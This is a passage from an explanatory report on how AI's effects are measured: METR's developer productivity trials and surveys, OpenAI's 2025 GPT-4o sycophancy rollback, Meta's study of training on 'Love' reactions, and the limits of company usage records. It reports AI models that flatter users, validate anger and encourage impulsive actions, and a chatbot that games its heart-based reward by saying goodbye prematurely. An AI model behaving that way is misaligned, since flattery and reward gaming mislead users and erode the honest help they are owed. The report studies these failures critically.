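The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. A log of acceptances would not record the time they spent reading suggestions they rejected or repairing ones they accepted. When they could use AI, they also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, so counting lines would have suggested a gain in productivity.

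The slowdown is specific to its setting. These developers knew their code extremely well, which left the AI little to add. Becker and colleagues thought better models or less familiar projects could give a different result. Plausible values for the slowdown also ranged widely, from 2% to 39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought these estimates probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have made developers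 choosier.

METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown found in the first trial is therefore not a reliable description of current tools. The trial still shows that skilled people can spend many hours with a tool and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

That matters for interpreting later surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. At the median, they reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, with the value estimate depending on the wording of the question. The speed gain may exceed the value gain because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that hardly needs one.

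In the survey, METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could check public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. The survey is still useful for tracking people's beliefs, but it can't replace measuring their output.

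### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it started withdrawing the update four days later. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, as the surveys of flattering chatbots found, so OpenAI thought this feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),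 OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a comparison on a small number of live users. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-risk topics, and no test that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

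Live users' approval could not have served as an independent check here, because a model that learns to win thumbs-up ratings by flattering people will also score better on a test that counts thumbs-up ratings.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when live comparisons look good, and to giving more weight to expert testers' impressions. It planned an optional early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These changes address the specific failure, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was before or after the update. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so its account can't establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

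Meta ran a test that isolates the effect of user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. One reward model predicted which replies would get a heart, and two others scored helpfulness and safety. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

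| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version therefore began saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished. Safety scores also fell in both trained versions. The paper's introduction describes gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results contradict this for the version that achieved 28%.

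Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart, so a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Han and colleagues defend hearts as a practical signal because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They preferred the version with the lower weight, which gained hearts while losing less helpfulness. But the helpfulness score came from a model trained on paid evaluators' preferences, so even that comparison did not directly check whether the answers were right.

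### What company records can and cannot show

Company records are very good evidence of how a product change affects users' behaviour. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Meta's test covered at least a million prompts for each version. With this much data and random assignment, a company can detect small effects and be fairly sure what caused them. Few academic experiments can match this, and none of the laboratory studies of training had as many real users.

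Comparisons without random assignment are much less reliable, because acceptance also depends on who the users are. Cursor reports that junior developers accept Tab's suggestions more often than senior developers do, but that senior developers accept agents' code more often. Each additional standard deviation of experience is associated with an acceptance rate for agents' edits about 6% higher. A firm that hired more senior staff might therefore see its acceptance rate for agents rise with no change to the software. In the Copilot data, American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends, mostly because different people were working.

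Records of activity raise a different problem, because they count code whether or not it was needed. The same page from Cursor cites a study in which companies merged 39% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) after the agent became the default. Cursor also publishes a "productivity index" based on the number of AI edits per developer, which nearly tripled during 2026, and the size of a typical pull request, which more than doubled. These figures show that developers are producing more code, but they would also rise if the AI wrote ten lines where three would do. METR's first trial suggests this can happen even while work slows down.

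Even a company's tests of correctness may depend partly on acceptance. Jain explains that Cursor builds its internal benchmark by tracing code that developers have committed (saved to the project) back to the request that produced it, and uses that code as the reference solution. This makes the tasks realistic, but if a developer committed code with an unnoticed bug, the reference solution could contain that bug.

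The same tracing could help solve the problem of late discovery. When a developer fixes a bug, the company could identify the suggestion that introduced it and count it against the model, even if the developer had accepted it months earlier. This would still miss bugs that nobody ever finds. The company could estimate how many there are by having independent programmers examine a random sample of accepted code, without telling them which parts the AI had written.
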